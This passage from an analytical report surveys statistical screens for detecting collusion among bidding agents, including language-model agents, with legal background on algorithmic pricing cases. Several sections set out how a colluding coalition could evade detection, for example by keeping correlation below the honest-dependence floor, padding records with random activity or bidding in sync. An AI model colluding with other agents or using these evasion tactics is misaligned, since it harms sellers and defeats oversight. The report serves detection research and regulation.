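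In a second experiment, the weak programs could distinguish only two kinds of starting hand. This time the weak colluders lost money together, and no score detected them. They were trying to collude but failing, like the metal sellers who earned less when they could exchange messages.

The scores also depend on how the observer estimates expected winnings. Mazrooei first assumed that everyone would match the current bet for the rest of the hand. With that assumption, all but one of the scores in two trial matches ranked a pair made up of a colluder and an honest player as more suspicious than the pair of colluders. The method worked only after Mazrooei replaced the assumption with a competent honest strategy, produced by the same kind of algorithm that had trained the players. An observer of language-model agents might not have a strategy that resembles the agents so closely. Mazrooei and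 colleagues present the method as a screen and do not claim it can establish whether a particular pair colluded.

*Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) uses mutual information, which measures how much one agent's actions reveal about another's, instead of estimating winnings. The paper reports that this measure detects different degrees of collusion in repeated rock paper scissors and in poker. However, it could also flag honest agents that share a language model.

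## How strong must coordination be before a test can find it?

Honest agents' bids can move together by chance, so a test can find coordination only if it makes bids move together more than they usually would by chance. The detection boundary is the strength of coordination below which a given test, or every possible test, fails to tell a coalition from chance. For a single pair of bidders, this boundary depends mainly on how many rounds the observer has recorded.

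If two agents bid independently for N rounds, the correlation between their residual bids is typically about 1/√N above or below zero, which is 0.07 for 200 rounds. An observer who tests one pair and accepts a 5 percent false-positive rate can flag any correlation more than 1.96/√N from zero. Testing more pairs makes a false positive more likely, so the threshold has to rise. Eight bidders form 28 pairs, and to keep the probability of flagging at least one honest pair at 5 percent, the observer can accept a false-positive rate of only about 0.18 percent per pair. That raises the threshold to 3.12/√N.

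Xu and colleagues simulated this case, with two coordinating bidders among the eight. In samples of 200 to 20,000 rounds, the test had a 50% detection rate when the correlation was 3.10 to 3.12 divided by √N, where N is the number of rounds. That correlation is about 0.22 for 200 rounds and about 0.022 for 20,000. Halving the smallest detectable correlation takes four times as many rounds, and no other test of a pair can beat this rate. The paper's approximate formula gives a constant of 3.8 instead of 3.1, but the exact threshold for 28 pairs matches the simulation.

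Detecting the weak correlation of 0.053 between copies of one language model would take about 3,500 rounds in a market of eight bidders. Adding bidders makes much less difference than adding rounds. Going from eight bidders to 1,000 raises the number of pairs to check to 499,500, but the constant rises only from 3.1 to 5.3.

The square-root law holds only if honest bids are uncorrelated. When honest bidders are similar, coordination below a certain strength can remain undetectable no matter how much data is collected.

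### A group hidden in a table of scores

A coalition of ten agents contains 45 pairs, which may look suspicious together even if no single pair does. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) works out how strong the evidence has to be to detect a coalition. The paper examines social-media accounts that act together to spread messages, but its mathematics requires only a score for each pair, so it can also describe bidders.

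The observer first tests every pair and gets a p-value, the probability that two independent agents would look at least this coordinated. The p-value becomes a score:

score = −log p − 1

where log is the natural logarithm. A p-value of 0.5 gives a score of −0.3, 0.05 gives 2.0, and 0.001 gives 5.9. Scores for independent pairs average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1.

The scores fill a table with a row and a column for each of the n agents. If k of them collude and the observer lists those k first, their raised scores form a square block in one corner. But the observer doesn't know which agents collude, so the raised scores are scattered around the table.

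The signal strength μ is the average score of the colluding pairs. When μ is 1, about 22 percent of colluding pairs would have a p-value below 0.05, compared with 5 percent of honest ones, so most of the coalition's pairs would look innocent if tested alone. (This uses the researchers' assumption that a colluding pair's p-value falls below x with probability x^λ, where λ is 1/(1 + μ).)

More rounds of data raise μ. For example, if the p-values come from correlated bids, a correlation of 0.07 gives a μ of about 1.2 over 200 rounds and about 3.2 over 800.

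### Three tests and a limit on all tests

The most thorough approach is a scan, which adds up the scores within every possible group of k agents and looks at the highest total. The scan has to allow for the best total that chance would produce among so many groups. It detects the coalition when μ is above

μ_scan = 2√(log(n/k) / (k − 1))

A test can detect weaker coordination in a larger coalition, because each new member forms a pair with every existing member. But 100 agents can form about 17 trillion groups of ten, so scanning every possible group is feasible only in small markets.

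A sum test is much faster, since it adds up all the scores in the table without looking for a group. Its boundary is

μ_sum = √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

At this μ, the coalition raises the expected total by one standard deviation. With a 5 percent false-positive rate, the test would detect it only about a quarter of the time, so reliable detection needs a clearly stronger signal.

The spectral test looks for the strongest pattern in the table. It gives each agent a weight, multiplies every score by the weights of the two agents involved, and searches for the weights that make the total largest. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1.) That largest total is the table's largest eigenvalue, which a computer can find quickly. For honest agents it is about 2√n. A coalition pushes it higher only when μ is above

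μ_spec = √n / (k − 1)

Iannucci and colleagues also derived a limit that applies to every possible test. They used the likelihood ratio L, which measures how much more probable a table of scores is if it contains a hidden group than if it doesn't. If L stays close to 1 on honest tables, no test can tell the two cases apart. How much L varies depends on its average square, which they calculated by imagining two groups of k agents picked at random. If the two groups share K members, then

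average of L² = average of (1 − μ²)^(−K(K−1)/2)

They set the boundary where this average reaches e, or about 2.72. Below the boundary, any test's false-positive rate and its rate of missed coalitions must add up to at least 0.34. A test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would therefore miss the coalition at least 29 percent of the time. For large n, the boundary is approximately

μ_IT = the smaller of √(2 log(n/k) / (k − 1)) and √2 n/k²

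The subscript stands for "information-theoretic" because the limit comes from what the data contain, not from computing power. The choice of e is partly a convention, and a stricter or looser standard would change the second term but not the first.

The table gives these boundaries for three markets.

| Agents | Coalition | No reliable test below | Scan works above | Spectral test works above | Sum test works above |
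|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.72 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.56 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 1.62 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

In the market of 100 agents, no test is reliable if μ is below about 0.72, an exhaustive scan works above about 1.01, and the fast spectral test works above about 1.11. Between 0.72 and 1.01, nobody has proved whether any test works. For scores that follow a bell curve, other researchers have shown with a more careful proof that no test is reliable below the scan's boundary, and the same may well be true here.

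These results all assume large n, and 100 agents is not very large. Solving the equation for L² exactly lowers the limit on all tests from 0.72 to 0.67. The scan's boundary moves much further. If an observer sets the threshold to allow for all 17 trillion groups with a 5 percent false-positive rate, μ must be about 1.7 to guarantee catching the coalition half the time. The spectral test also has only a small gap to detect at this size. With μ at 1.5, the largest eigenvalue should be about 20.9, compared with 20 for honest agents.

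### Impossible, hard and easy

Iannucci and colleagues divide coalitions into three regions. Detection is impossible when μ is below the limit that applies to every test. It is easy when either the spectral test or the sum test works. In between, detection is hard, meaning a slow search might succeed where those two fast tests fail.

The hard region is wide for a coalition of 30 among 1,000 agents. A scan could detect the coalition at a μ of 0.70, but it would have to check more than 10⁵⁷ groups, and the spectral test doesn't work until μ reaches 1.09. With 100 colluders among 1,000, the hard region disappears, because adding up all the scores does as well as any test can. The same is true for coalitions larger than about n^(2/3).

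If the coalition has at least √n members, a widely believed conjecture implies that no fast test can do much better than the sum test in the hard region. The conjecture is that no fast algorithm can find a small, fully connected group hidden in a random network. For smaller coalitions there is no such result near the boundary, so "hard" means only that the spectral and sum tests fail.

Detecting a coalition can also be easier than identifying its members. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents collude with a μ of 0.25. The sum test can detect the collusion but can't identify the members, and the spectral test needs a μ of 0.32.

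*Inference of rankings planted in random tournaments* (Kunisky, Spielman and Yu, 2024) reports a much larger gap of this kind in another problem. An observer sees the result of one comparison between each pair of n items. Either the results are random, or each agrees with a hidden ranking with probability ½ + γ. The observer can tell that a ranking exists once γ is well above n^(−3/4), but can't work out even roughly what it is until γ reaches about n^(−1/2). With 10,000 items, and ignoring constants, these thresholds are 0.001 for detecting the ranking and 0.01 for recovering it. Here γ measures noise in the comparisons, unlike the cooperation weight at which an agent's own ranking changes. The problem doesn't involve a coalition, but it shows that hidden structure can be detectable without being identifiable, so a test that reliably detects collusion may not reliably identify the colluding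 agents.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

Besides bids, an observer may see how AI agents rank suppliers, which tasks they choose, and when they act. A coalition could leave some evidence in each.

Suppose there are M kinds of evidence, each gives every pair a score, and the scores are independent. The observer adds up each pair's M scores. For a colluding pair, the average total is Mμ. The standard deviation for honest pairs grows only to √M, because chance highs and lows partly cancel. Dividing by √M puts the total back on the original scale, where the signal is now

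Mμ / √M = √M × μ

Every boundary for a single kind of evidence therefore falls by a factor of √M when M kinds are combined. In the market of 100 agents, four kinds of evidence with a μ of 0.6 each would have a combined μ of 1.2. That is enough for the spectral test, although no test could reliably detect the coalition from any one of the four. Iannucci and colleagues checked the rule by simulating scans of 30 agents, with coalitions of three to five agents and up to 256 kinds of evidence. The boundary fell slightly faster than √M, and came closest to the rule for the largest coalitions.

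The gain depends on every kind of evidence containing the signal. If one kind has a μ of 1.5 and three others contain no signal, the combined signal is 1.5/√4, or 0.75. Adding those three moves the coalition from the easy region almost to the impossible one.

*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) describes how a coalition could exploit this. Accounts that coordinate on hashtags could also like posts or follow others at random, so that the hashtags count for little in the combined record. The paper recommends keeping the kinds of activity separate at first, both for this reason and because they happen at different speeds. People usually repost a message much faster than they join a conversation about it.

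When the 2026 study combined seven kinds of activity by real accounts, the gain was much smaller than √7, or about 2.6. Most pairs had little to combine, because two accounts got a score for an activity only if they had both acted on the same thing. In a typical operation, the average pair had scores for only 1.34 of the seven kinds. Different members of an operation also took part in different activities, so combining them averaged strong evidence with weak. Combining put more operations in the easy region than a typical single activity would, but every operation that was easy to detect from the combined data was already easy to detect from at least one activity alone.

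### A test on 26 influence operations

The seven activities were using hashtags, sharing links, mentioning people, replying to posts, replying to accounts, reposting posts, and reposting accounts. The data came from 26 known influence operations, which are campaigns that use coordinated accounts to manipulate public debate. It also included ordinary accounts for comparison, which earlier researchers had picked because they used the same hashtags as the operations on the same dates.

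To score a pair of accounts, Iannucci and colleagues looked at each item that both had acted on, such as a hashtag or a post. They measured the average time between one account's action and the other's next action on that item. Then they randomised the timing of the actions 100 times and counted how often the random gaps were at least as short as the real ones. They combined the results for all the items the pair shared.

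The outcome depends on how the researchers randomise the times, because that determines what counts as chance. They tried four null models, each based on a different pattern of normal timing.

| Timing treated as normal | Data sets in the easy region | Median share of the group found there |
|---|---|---|
| Any time while that kind of activity was under way | 84% | 62% |
| Any time while the account was active | 81% | 66% |
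| The account's usual hours, on the days it acted | 54% | 56% |
| Bursts of interest in each item | 36% | 35% |

The 199 data sets include one for each activity in each operation and a combined one for each operation. The last column shows how well the spectral method did when given the number of colluders to look for. In the other two regions it usually found little of the group, with a median share of at most 4 percent in the hard region and zero in the impossible one. But it did better than random guessing in 37 of 88 hard cases and 22 of 81 impossible ones, counting results under all four null models.

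This comparison supports the theory less strongly than it first appears to, because it is partly circular. The researchers calculated μ from the accounts they already knew to be colluding, so they were checking whether groups with high scores are easy to find by their scores. An investigator without those labels can't calculate μ or know which region a case is in. The boundaries are more useful for planning, because an investigator can use them to estimate how strongly a coalition of a given size would have to coordinate before a test could find it in the available data.

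Even in the easy region, the spectral method did no better than random guessing in 28 of the 162 data sets when the null model allowed for each account's active period.

The null model that allowed for bursts of interest found no signal at all in half of the data sets. The data included only a sample of ordinary accounts, so many posts and links had just two accounts acting on them. Redrawing the times from those same two accounts can't make their real timing look unusual, so coordination looked normal. Oddly, the spectral method still found a median of 23 percent of the group in those data sets, more than in the hard region.

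The two simplest null models had the opposite fault. They flagged ordinary accounts as suspiciously synchronised, because real people post at similar hours and react to the same news. Yet they were best at finding the operations, which Iannucci and colleagues suspect reflects how the data were collected. The data include only operations that platforms caught, so accounts that hide their timing better may be missing. The researchers also had at most 100 posts from each ordinary account, all from particular dates, which could make those accounts look less synchronised than the colluders. Procurement screens trained on known cartels have a similar weakness, because those cartels are also the ones that were caught.

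The spectral method was competitive with older ones. The 2025 paper had tested 20 methods on the same operations, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged accounts that were guilty with the share of guilty accounts that were flagged. The best of them had a median F1 of 0.39. The spectral method reached 0.62 using only reposts of the same post, but 0.40 across all seven activities. The comparison was not exact, because the spectral method was given the number of accounts to look for, while the older methods were scored on whichever of their clusters best matched the operation.

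### Dense groups turn up almost everywhere

Many investigators search for a group whose members are unusually closely linked, then check whether such a group could have arisen by chance. Iannucci and colleagues checked by shuffling the scores among the pairs and repeating the search. If the original group was denser than nearly all the groups found in the shuffled data, the result was statistically significant.

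The test was significant in almost every data set, including those where the group contained none of the colluders. With the null model based on accounts' usual hours, for example, it was significant in 46 of the 51 data sets in the impossible region, but the median share of the operation found was zero.

In the combined data, the spectral method returned mostly ordinary accounts. A median of 4 to 22 percent of the accounts it returned belonged to the operation, depending on the null model. The groups it returned also looked more coordinated than the operation itself, with average scores typically 1.5 to 3.8 times as high.

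A shuffling test can't distinguish collusion from shared interests. It compares the real table with copies in which the high scores are scattered at random, so a significant result shows only that the real scores are clustered. Ordinary accounts with shared interests also form clusters, as honest reviewers do when they bid on each other's papers.

### From social-media accounts to bidding agents

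Parts of this model suit AI agents' bids better than they suit social media. If the agents all bid in the same auctions, the observer can compare every pair. On social media, many pairs never act on the same item, so the researchers had to score those pairs zero. All the agents in an auction also bid at the same time, so the observer doesn't have to decide how close in time two actions must be to count as happening together.

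The comparison fails if the coalition's members avoid each other. In many rings, firms not meant to win don't bid. Two agents that never entered the same auction would have no score, though staying apart might be how they collude. If agents take turns bidding high, their bids might be negatively correlated, and a test that checks only for positive correlation would miss them.

The model also assumes that the scores of different pairs are independent once the null model has accounted for ordinary behaviour. This can't be quite true of bids. If B's bids have a correlation of 0.9 with both A's and C's, then A's and C's must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. Adding up the three scores as if they were independent evidence would overstate the case against the group.

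Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi (2015), in *Detecting positive correlations in a multivariate sample*, avoid this problem by modelling the bids themselves instead of scores for pairs (they describe the data as general measurements). In each of m rounds, every honest agent's residual is an independent draw from a bell curve. Each of the k colluders combines a draw of its own with one that the whole coalition shares:

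residual = √ρ × (shared draw) + √(1 − ρ) × (own draw)

Any two colluders then have a correlation of ρ.

Their tests use the fact that independent residuals tend to cancel out when added together, while correlated ones don't. One test adds up all the agents' residuals in each round, squares the total, and sums the squares over the rounds. A scan does the same for every possible group of k agents. A third test looks only at the pair with the highest correlation. With 100 agents, ten colluders, 200 rounds and a 5 percent false-positive rate, each test would catch the coalition about half the time at roughly these correlations:

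| Test | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| Scan of every group of ten | 0.11 |
| Most correlated pair | 0.15 |
| Total of all bids | 0.19 |

Checking the most correlated pair does nearly as well as the scan and needs only 4,950 comparisons. It has an advantage here because a coalition of ten contains 45 pairs, and finding one suspicious pair is enough.

When the coalition is much smaller than √n and there are plenty of rounds, Arias-Castro and colleagues show that the boundary for all tests is, apart from a constant,

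ρ ≈ √(log n / (mk))

For coalitions much larger than √n, the test based on the total works once ρ is well above n/(k²√m). This threshold is close to the best possible unless the coalition and the number of rounds are both very large. Both expressions have √m in the denominator, so the square-root law for pairs also applies to groups.

If the number of rounds is small compared with log n, where n is the number of agents, no test can reliably detect a small coalition unless its members bid almost identically. With 1,000 agents, log n is about 7, so a handful of auctions would not be enough. This limit could matter for AI agents that firms replace or restart often, because each new version may leave only a short record.

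Both models also assume one coalition, whose members are all about equally coordinated, and that everyone else is independent. The simulated reviewers in CABAL violated this by forming eight separate rings of two or three. A scan for a single group of 18 would mostly add up the scores of pairs of reviewers from different rings, who were not colluding with each other. The researchers' own operations were similarly divided, with different accounts taking part in different activities.

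The assumption about everyone else may be the hardest to meet. If 20 honest firms rent the same language model, their agents could form a larger block of raised scores than a coalition of five, and any of these tests might find that block first. The observer could try to remove the similarity with a better null model, but the social-media results show that a null model that treats too much as normal can also hide the coalition. The risk is higher if the coalition's members coordinate by using the same software as everyone else.

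## How often are honest agents accused, and what does it cost them?

When colluders are rare, even an accurate screen will mostly flag honest agents. Forty bidders form 780 pairs, and a ring of three bidders contains only 3 of them. A screen that catches all 3 with a 5 percent false-positive rate will also flag about 39 of the 777 honest pairs. Only 3 of its 42 flags, or about 7 percent, are correct.

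If π is the share of pairs that collude and α is the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = (π × power) / [π × power + (1 − π) × α]

With a ring of ten, 45 of the 780 pairs collude, and about 55 percent of the pairs flagged by the same screen would be colluding. To reach that percentage with the ring of three, the screen would need a false-positive rate of about 0.3 percent. An observer rarely knows how large the ring is.

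Each honest bidder belongs to 39 pairs and has an 86 percent chance of appearing in at least one wrongly flagged pair if the screen's errors are independent. About 32 of the 37 honest bidders would then come under suspicion. In practice, the errors would probably cluster on fewer bidders, such as those that share a supplier with many others.

### The floor in a live auction

This arithmetic assumes that the false-positive rate is 5 percent. If honest bidders' bids move together but the observer sets the threshold as though they were independent, the screen will flag many more honest bidders. To hold the rate at 5 percent, the observer has to set the threshold above the correlations of 95 percent of honest pairs. This minimum is the honest-dependence floor, which Xu and colleagues measured in the auction market on the Ethereum blockchain.

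A blockchain is a public record of transactions that grows one block at a time. On Ethereum, firms called builders assemble blocks and bid to have theirs added next. The highest bidder wins and pays the proposer, the participant whose turn it is to add a block. The data cover 24 days, 5,408 rounds and 77,684 bids from 39 builders. Public information left 44.5 percent of the variance between builders' bids unexplained, and the researchers correlated the unexplained parts of the bids for each pair of builders.

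To test whether a longer record would lower the floor, they took the 55 pairs with at least 3,000 shared rounds and recalculated the correlations from smaller samples of those rounds. They also shuffled the bids to see how strongly unrelated bidders would correlate by chance.

| Rounds used | Correlation exceeded by the top 5% of real pairs | Same figure after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
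| 300 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

The chance correlations shrink as the record grows, in line with the square-root law. The real ones barely change, because these builders' bids do move together. A longer record gives a more precise estimate of a correlation of 0.9 but doesn't make it smaller.

Many of the most similar pairs turned out to be two identities of one operator. When Xu and colleagues removed the pairs they could identify as such, the floor was 0.81. When they also removed pairs that submitted their bids at nearly the same time, it fell to 0.50. They report the whole range because the second step assumes that builders who submit together share infrastructure. If some of them are real competitors, 0.50 is too low.

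They calculate that this floor is 20 to 32 times the threshold that chance alone would require. That comparison uses a record of 20,000 rounds, but the market data contain only 5,408. When they shuffled the actual data, the threshold came to 0.088, which makes the floor about six to nine times the threshold.

A coalition can stay below the floor by keeping its correlation at the level of honest pairs. Xu and colleagues estimate that five builders with a correlation of 0.50 could take 4.6 percent of proposers' revenue, and two builders about 0.5 percent. At a correlation of 0.905, roughly the floor before any cleaning, the figures are 10.6 and 0.9 percent. The timing filter roughly halves what a coalition could take unnoticed. Members could evade the filter by submitting their bids together, but they would then look like a single operator.

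Nobody has confirmed that the pairs behind the floor are honest. Xu and colleagues call them "lawful-or-unattributed", and in the 24-day data they know the operators of only 9 of the 39 builders. If some of the other 30 were colluding, part of the floor would come from collusion. Conley and Decarolis had the same problem with the construction firms they used for comparison.

### Lawful reasons for moving together

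One Ethereum operator lawfully ran six identities. Pairs of identities with the same operator typically had a correlation of about 0.91. In the five pairs that moved almost in lockstep, the correlation reached 0.992, and one identity took the lead from the other only 3 to 6 percent of the time. A collusion screen would flag these pairs first.

Separate firms may also share suppliers or forecasts, which they have little reason to disclose to an observer.

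The floor among language-model agents is hard to estimate because block builders don't use language models to bid. Copies of one model made only slightly similar bids in Xu and colleagues' own experiment, while Sheng and Guo's advertising agents, which saw the same demand signal, were much more alike. The floor in a real market may depend more on what the agents read than on which model they run.

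### Repairs that failed

Xu and colleagues tried three ways to lower the floor, one of which was to identify builders that belonged to the same operator and exclude those pairs. They report a floor of 0.81 after this kind of cleaning, but they also say that identifying operators lowered it only from 0.916 to 0.905, so the benefit is uncertain.

They also removed the five strongest patterns in the builders' bids, which together made up 85.8 percent of the variation. This is a standard way to remove common influences when nobody knows what they are. The floor fell only to 0.825, while the correlation that shuffled pairs reached by chance rose from 0.114 to 0.233. The change would have made the screen worse at detecting collusion and not much fairer to honest builders.

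The remaining repair was to collect more data, which fails for the reason the table shows.

### Counting independent decision-makers

Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should ask how many independent decision-makers a market has, instead of trying to distinguish a conspiracy from one operator with several identities. They measure this with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the bidders' shares. Ten equal bidders score 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and a single bidder scores 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal bidders that would make a market just as concentrated.

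They applied the index to one day of bidding, using each builder's share of the leading bids.

| Grouping | Units counted | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every identity separate | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| Identities with the same known operator combined | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| Identities that bid alike also combined | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

A proposer who saw 40 names might think the market was highly competitive, when it was about as concentrated as one with four equal bidders. The proposer could respond to this concentration without accusing anyone, for example by seeking new builders. But the level of concentration doesn't show whether the operators compete with one another, and a seller may do better with four bidders who compete hard than with fifteen who make little effort.

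Correlations between residual bids were fairly good at identifying shared operators. A threshold of 0.80 flagged 96 percent of the 24 pairs known to share an operator, along with 5.4 percent of the other pairs. Some of the flags in this second group may be correct, because those pairs could share an operator that nobody has identified. The 24 known pairs come from just six operators, so the accuracy could be quite different elsewhere.

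Grouping identities by their bids alone was much less reliable. At a threshold of 0.90, it split five identities that belonged to one operator and merged two separate operators that together made 17.5 percent of the leading bids. If a rule limited how much one operator could win, mistaking two operators for one in this way would penalise two honest competitors.

The operator data cover only 24 of the 48 builders active that day. One of the two data sources identifies builders only from blocks they have won, so it misses any builder that never wins. Using a longer record made the coverage worse because it sampled fewer rounds per day and rarely included the details needed to identify a winner. Xu and colleagues had no third source to check the labels against, and they don't claim the result holds on other days.

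### What a wrong flag costs

A flagged firm may have to hand over records, pay lawyers and explain itself to customers, even if investigators clear it. Being barred from contracts costs a firm more. Idowu and colleagues report that the World Bank barred one construction firm from its projects for two years, and another for four and a half, over collusion and other misconduct.

They suggest similar penalties for AI agents. A platform could restrict a flagged agent to certain trading partners, suspend it, or ban it permanently. It could also take away the agent's memory or tools, or give it a low trust score. An honest agent with a low score would keep losing valuable business long after the false accusation.

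The seller also loses money if it excludes an honest bidder. In the advertising auction, the ring of A and B lowered the average price from 60 to about 51. If the seller wrongly excludes one of three honest bidders, the other two each bid half of what the slot is worth to them, and the average price falls to 40. The mistake costs the seller 20 a day, more than twice what it loses to the ring.

Excluding a real colluder can also lower the seller's revenue in such a small market. With B gone, A and C would compete honestly, but the average price would be 40, down from 51 when A and B were colluding. To avoid that loss, the seller would need to replace B or use a penalty that kept B in the auction. In a market with ten honest bidders, losing one lowers the average price only from about 98 to about 96.

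Screening can also change how honest agents behave. Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh penalties could make agents too cautious to cooperate even when it would be useful, such as when delivery agents combine their routes. A screen based on similarity would discourage firms from using the same model as their rivals, even if it was the best available. They could switch to a worse model or add random variation to their bids, and either would cost them money.

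Automatic penalties can also fall on honest agents. In a simulation reviewed by Idowu and colleagues, Chica and colleagues (2024) penalised pricing agents that charged more than the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty rose. In a real market, the same rule would also penalise an honest seller that charged more because it had higher costs or a better product.

### Choosing a threshold

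How strict a screen should be depends on the costs of its two kinds of error. Let F be the cost of wrongly acting against an honest group, M the cost of leaving a coalition alone, and p the probability that a flagged group is colluding. Acting is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose missing a coalition costs 100 times as much as checking whether two bidders have the same owner. The check is then worth making whenever the probability of collusion is above about 1 percent, so an observer should follow up even flags that are right only 7 percent of the time. If excluding an honest bidder does as much harm as missing a coalition, exclusion requires a probability above 50 percent, so those flags alone would not justify it.

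The rule also helps set the screen's threshold. In the advertising auction, the seller had to choose between flagging average prices below 55 and flagging only those below 50.

| Threshold | Honest groups flagged | Rings missed |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 6% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 67% |

The expected cost of errors for each group is

(1 − π) × (false-positive rate) × F + π × (1 − power) × M

where π is now the share of groups that contain a ring. If one group in 100 does, the threshold of 55 is better only when missing a ring costs more than about ten times as much as a wrong flag. If one group in ten does, 55 is better as soon as the two errors cost about the same.

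In practice, few observers could estimate these numbers confidently. Xu and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and reported the trade-offs, but say they did not derive any threshold from the costs of errors. Still, a 5 percent false-positive rate is only a convention, and it makes little sense to use the same rate for a quiet check of ownership records and for a permanent ban.

### What the law requires beyond parallel behaviour

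Courts guard against false positives by not treating similar prices alone as proof of an offence. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that competitors may act in parallel because each is pursuing its own interest. A plaintiff without direct evidence of an agreement must therefore point to additional circumstances, known as plus factors. The court listed a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, and said that there may be others.

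Of the tests in earlier sections, the one for correlation between residual bids can provide evidence of parallel behaviour. The missing-bids test and the regret audit check whether firms pass up profit they could have made by competing, which is close to what the court means by conduct against a firm's own interest.

The case concerned casino hotels in Atlantic City that used the same pricing software, Rainmaker. Guests alleged that each hotel supplied its private prices and occupancy figures, and accepted the recommended room rate about 90 percent of the time. According to the complaint, room revenue rose about 22 percent between 2017 and 2019 while occupancy fell 8 percent, although casino hotels had traditionally kept rooms cheap to attract gamblers. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Third Circuit revived it in July 2026. The Third Circuit did not decide whether the allegations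 were true, and said there was nothing inherently wrong with pricing algorithms. *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit* (Santoni, 2026) reported in October that the court had refused to reconsider.

Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review it. Lawyers disagree on whether the two rulings conflict. Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* describes a growing split between the courts, while Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the different outcomes to the facts each group of guests alleged. In the Atlantic City case, the court found it plausible that the hotels had agreed with one another and that the software drew on competitors' private data.

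European Union law also requires more than similar prices to prove collusion. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", which are looser forms of coordination. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1993), the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves such coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation. One operator with several identities, or a supplier shared by two bidders, could be such an explanation, so the honest-dependence floor matters for legal proof as well as for statistical tests.

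A shared computer system can provide evidence of collusion. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message about a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that sending the message did not by itself prove that the agencies knew about it, but that a court could presume they took part if they did know and failed to distance themselves from the plan. It is unclear how this would apply when an AI agent receives the message, because its owner may never have read it.

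### RealPage and California's new law

In the best-known American dispute, the Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software, which recommends rents to landlords, used confidential data from their competitors. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage must accept a court-appointed monitor, according to the Justice Department. It must also stop marketing algorithms that use competitors' sensitive data less than a year old or tied to active leases (Mondaq, *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*). Rico (2025) reported that the company would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

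In a separate case brought by renters, a federal judge gave final approval on October 15, 2026, to settlements in which 41 property companies will pay $359.9 million while denying that they did anything illegal. The case continues against RealPage and the remaining defendants, according to Realtid's Swedish report *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, although Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, treats the settlements as its end. Several states are also pursuing their own claims. The payments don't show how many of the 41 companies colluded, since an honest landlord might also settle to avoid the risk of a long trial.

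These cases depend heavily on private data that competitors pool through one supplier. Two firms that rent the same language model and give it only public information would be harder to sue on that basis. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, might apply to them. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price (GovBuddy, *AB 325*, 2025). Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) notes that the definition does not distinguish between public and private data.

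Using such an algorithm is not illegal in itself under AB 325. A person breaks the law by using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, or by coercing someone else to adopt the prices it recommends. Firms whose agents merely happen to set similar prices would have done neither.

The law also makes it easier to start a case. A complaint under California's antitrust act now has to show only that a conspiracy is plausible, and need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* contrasts this with a stricter federal standard, though the Third Circuit also asked only whether a conspiracy was plausible at this stage. Like lowering the threshold on a screen, this means that fewer coalitions escape and more honest firms have to defend themselves, although plaintiffs still have to prove the conspiracy to win.

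### How a screen leads to a case

Competition authorities run cheap screens before they investigate, which fits the cost rule, but proof usually comes from other sources. The European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016 after one of them, MAN, revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues report that MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by confessing.

An authority can also change the market without fining anyone. When container shipping companies appeared to be signalling future price rises through public announcements, the European Commission had them stop publishing non-binding price intentions. This remedy harms an honest firm much less than a fine or a ban, so an authority can reasonably use it on weaker evidence.

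Discovery, when each side can demand the other's records, is the expensive stage of a private lawsuit. The Atlantic City guests could not say how Rainmaker combined the hotels' data, and the lower court had counted that against them. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel-Casinos*, the appeals court ruled that they did not have to explain how the software worked before they had a chance to see the defendants' records.

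## Do messages, logs or internal states reveal what bids do not?

Bids can show that two agents' behavior is correlated without showing why. An investigator with wider access could examine the agents' messages, the logs of what each agent received and did, or the models' internal states. Researchers have recently tried all three approaches on AI agents.

### Messages that look like teamwork

Nakamura and colleagues designed Colosseum to compare what agents write to one another with what they do. The agents work on shared tasks for which the researchers know the best possible result. In one task, each agent picks a software ticket, and the team loses points if two agents pick the same one.

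The researchers measure harm as regret, as in the pricing audits, here meaning the reward an agent missed through its own choice. They then compare the coalition with its teammates:

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

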